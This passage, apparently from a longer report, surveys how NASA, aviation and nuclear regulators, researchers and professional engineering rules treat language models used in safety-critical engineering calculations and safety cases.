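NASA addresses AI directly in *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, an undated topic in its software handbook. Until agency policy evolves, NASA recommends that projects limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case and risk controls. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NASA wants a safety case for AI to cover hazards such as hallucinations, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk.

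This is guidance, and most of it describes what projects "should" do. The binding rules are in NASA's software engineering requirements (NPR 7150.2), which also apply to AI.

NASA's handbook allows AI in safety-critical code if a project has vetted its plans for development, training and testing and can explain why it needs AI there. But it says there is no provable way yet to certify AI for safety-critical roles, so projects must keep human oversight and independent verification. To be approved, a safety case would therefore probably have to rely more on those checks than on evidence about the model.

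The handbook reserves AI for problems that programmers can't solve with explicit rules. Explicit rules can handle a unit conversion or a simple interlock, so neither would justify running a language model inside the control system. The handbook is much less direct about whether an engineer may ask a model to help write the interlock.

NASA suggests handling uncertainty with measures such as comparing several generated answers and sending doubtful ones to a person. These measures wouldn't have helped with Inconel 690, where all the answers left out the same thing.

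NASA also wants projects to measure how well human oversight works, for example by recording how often people override the system. But if overrides fall from 5% to 1%, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful. A project could tell which by adding known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Aviation authorities

US aviation policy on generative AI mostly concerns the government's own staff. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), an internal notice for employees and contractors, took effect on 23 March 2025 and was due to expire a year later. AIN's *FAA sets interim AI policy agency personnel* (2025) reports that staff must not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. For example, an FAA engineer could not cite a chatbot's assessment that a design is safe as grounds for approving it.

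The notice didn't apply to aircraft manufacturers. DOT (2026), the AI policy of the FAA's parent body, the US Department of Transportation, excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. Manufacturers still have to satisfy the ordinary rules, including those on tools. Neither the notice nor the policy covers a private pilot who asks ChatGPT for a route, as Halle did.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly applies the older principle to AI tools. In a discussion paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. It says an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough,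 because people may trust a system too much or too little.

The paper has no legal force, and the formal European rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, and that EASA will extend them to generative AI later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

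New technical standards may eventually cover qualification in more detail. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists the draft standard ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI that EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE plan to publish at the end of 2026.

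### The UK nuclear regulator

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published its strategic approach to AI in April 2024. In September 2024, the ONR and the Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a paper on what developers of nuclear AI should consider, but neither document sets a pass-or-fail test for language models.

ONR then commissioned Adelard to study how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations. The report, dated 4 March 2026, is a contractor's advice and is not binding. It recommends analysing the whole system, including the people in it, before examining the AI component.

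Many proposed uses of AI in the nuclear industry are in design and maintenance, where Adelard thinks verifying the output may be more feasible. But it also expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models. A plant that bans chatbots from its own engineering office could still buy a controller containing such code, in which case its checks on purchased equipment would matter more than its policy on chatbots.

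### Can a model write the safety case?

Adelard mentions safety cases among the documents that generative AI might produce. A safety case could contain the same kind of plausible error as a calculation. For instance, one that included the redundancy FLAGPT invented might be well organised and easy to follow but present an unsafe cabin air supply as safe.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that models can do this work. Both work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA's Langley Research Center. They found 14 relevant works, including papers, preprints and theses. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of a safety argument, four to translate parts of one into a formal notation, and six to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. If a safety case claims that two pumps make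 a loss of cooling unlikely, a possible defeater is that both pumps use the same power supply.

Only eight of the 14 works described a study of whether the method was effective. In four, researchers quizzed models. One group asked 13 knowledge questions, such as how many elements a standard diagram can contain, and gave six small writing tasks. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals. A model could therefore score well without being able to judge whether an aircraft is safe.

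Six studies compared a model's output with human-written work. In one, a model looked for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It completely identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. But the published examples in such tests predate the models' training cut-off, so the models may have reproduced text they had already seen. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what real certification involves. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

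Graydon and Lehman also found little evidence about how well people would supervise the model, which requires them to review arguments rather than write them. They list 14 open questions, such as whether reviewers would notice evidence against the argument and whether the total cost of certification would fall. They doubt the cost would fall much, because the thinking is the hard part and a model mainly saves typing. They also point out that a checklist of common defeaters might help engineers as much as a model would.

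The survey shows a lack of evidence that models work, not evidence that they fail. It also dates from May 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. That improvement could weaken the objection about ability, but it isn't evidence of how well people supervise the models.

Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, has replied to the study. The company argues that people now prepare compliance evidence by hand, which is slow and error-prone, and that models can draft it if engineers restrict them to verifiable sources. Parasoft has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the restriction would help prevent invented evidence. It wouldn't stop a model from citing a real test report for a claim that the test doesn't support, and a reviewer who only confirmed that the report existed would miss the error.

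Bloomfield (2025) makes a broader argument for using models in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, though not in reply to Graydon and Lehman. He raises the possibility that human work is a poor standard to defend. He says engineers should justify using AI for now, but may have to justify not using it in future.

Bloomfield also distinguishes people who produce a good safety case because they struggle with it from those who do so despite the struggle. This may be the most important point in the disagreement. A model that writes the argument could leave a problem undiscovered, such as two pumps sharing a power supply, if engineers find such problems by working through the argument themselves. But if the struggle is mostly with formatting and cross-references, a model could remove it with little harm to safety. Safety cases probably involve both kinds of work, so testing models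 on each separately would be useful.

### Choosing the task and the tests

Thomas and Wagner (2026) are more optimistic than Graydon and Lehman. *Culture Clashes*, their SAE paper from April, examines uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. They conclude that models can bring substantial benefits as support tools but are a significant source of risk without suitable safeguards. They warn against both relying on useful tools too much and rejecting them without good reason.

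Thomas and Wagner classify uses by how independently the model acts, how much its work affects the system, and how observable its output is. When a model simplifies a Boolean formula, its output is highly observable because a program can compare it with the original. A list of hazards is less observable because a reader can check every hazard on it and still not notice that one is missing. Both tasks could affect safety equally, but the list needs much more independent work from an engineer.

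Once an organisation has chosen a task, it has to decide how to test the model. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework from Idaho National Laboratory that covers four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each phase, the evaluator asks whether the team has built the system correctly, whether it works as intended, and how it compares with alternatives. Both automatic tests and people can help answer each question, which gives 24 types of evaluation.

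An organisation needn't use all 24. Boring and colleagues recommend matching the effort to the risk, so a narrow tool with no safety role might need only a few. A minor update to an established model might need only enough tests to show that it hasn't become worse.

An engineering office that rents access to a commercial model can do little about the first two phases, because it can't inspect the training data or the development process. But it can test the model on the kinds of calculation the office does before using it, and repeat the tests after every update. The tests could use a few hundred solved problems, preferably unpublished ones that can't have been in the training data.

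The framework helps users choose types of evaluation, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Projects following NASA's handbook likewise have to define their own acceptable error rates, because the handbook doesn't give any. Users of either document therefore have to decide whether one wrong answer in 1,000 is good enough for a particular calculation, and that decision should depend on what happens to the wrong answer.

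### The engineer who signs

Most engineering calculations outside aviation software have no equivalent of DO-330, and much depends on the person who signs the work. US states generally allow licensed engineers to sign and seal only work done by them or under their direct control. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics has a similar rule, and also prohibits engineers from signing work on subjects in which they lack competence.

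These principles are much older than language models and developed mainly for work by assistants and colleagues, but they can also apply to a model's answer. An engineer who seals a beam calculation is responsible for it whether the formula came from a handbook, a junior colleague or ChatGPT. The competence requirement matters particularly here because a model can produce a professional-looking calculation on a subject the engineer couldn't have handled alone, and the engineer may be unable to recognise a conceptual error in it.

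Direct control is harder to interpret. An engineer can ask a junior colleague why they chose a formula, correct a misunderstanding and expect the correction to last. The engineer can't rely on a model's explanation, or on a correction to last. The safest interpretation is that engineers should sign only what they could defend without the model's help, which usually means they can derive the result or confirm it independently.

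A signature identifies who is responsible but doesn't improve the check. Captain Pearson was responsible for Air Canada 143's fuel and still missed the unit error. Responsibility also becomes less clear when software acts without a person approving each step. EASA says authorities should ask applicants who remains responsible in such cases.

### Questions asked before the calculation begins

Many engineers probably use chatbots before they write anything that another person will review. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot which load cases matter for a bracket, gets five, and carefully calculates each one by hand. The calculation file contains five correct results and no sign that a chatbot suggested the load cases.

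Under the aviation rules, the chatbot would not need qualification, because the engineer doesn't use it to show compliance with an objective. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives such informal use no special treatment. The rules rely on later verification to find any mistake, whatever its source.

That works well for a wrong formula, which a reviewer can find in the file, but less well for a sixth load case that the chatbot left out. A reviewer who checks each of the five results will find nothing wrong, and will notice the missing case only by working out independently which cases should be included.

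Informal use can also make the review less independent. A second engineer might ask the same chatbot the same question and get the same five cases, just as everyone in Montreal used the same conversion factor. Independent review usually requires a different person to do the check, but that person may rely on the same source.

NASA expects projects to record the prompts, models and settings used in the AI systems they build, so that others can trace a result. For informal AI use, an engineering office could do something simpler and save the question and answer with the calculation. The reviewer would then know which assumptions came from a model, and could avoid asking that model again until they had made their own list of assumptions.
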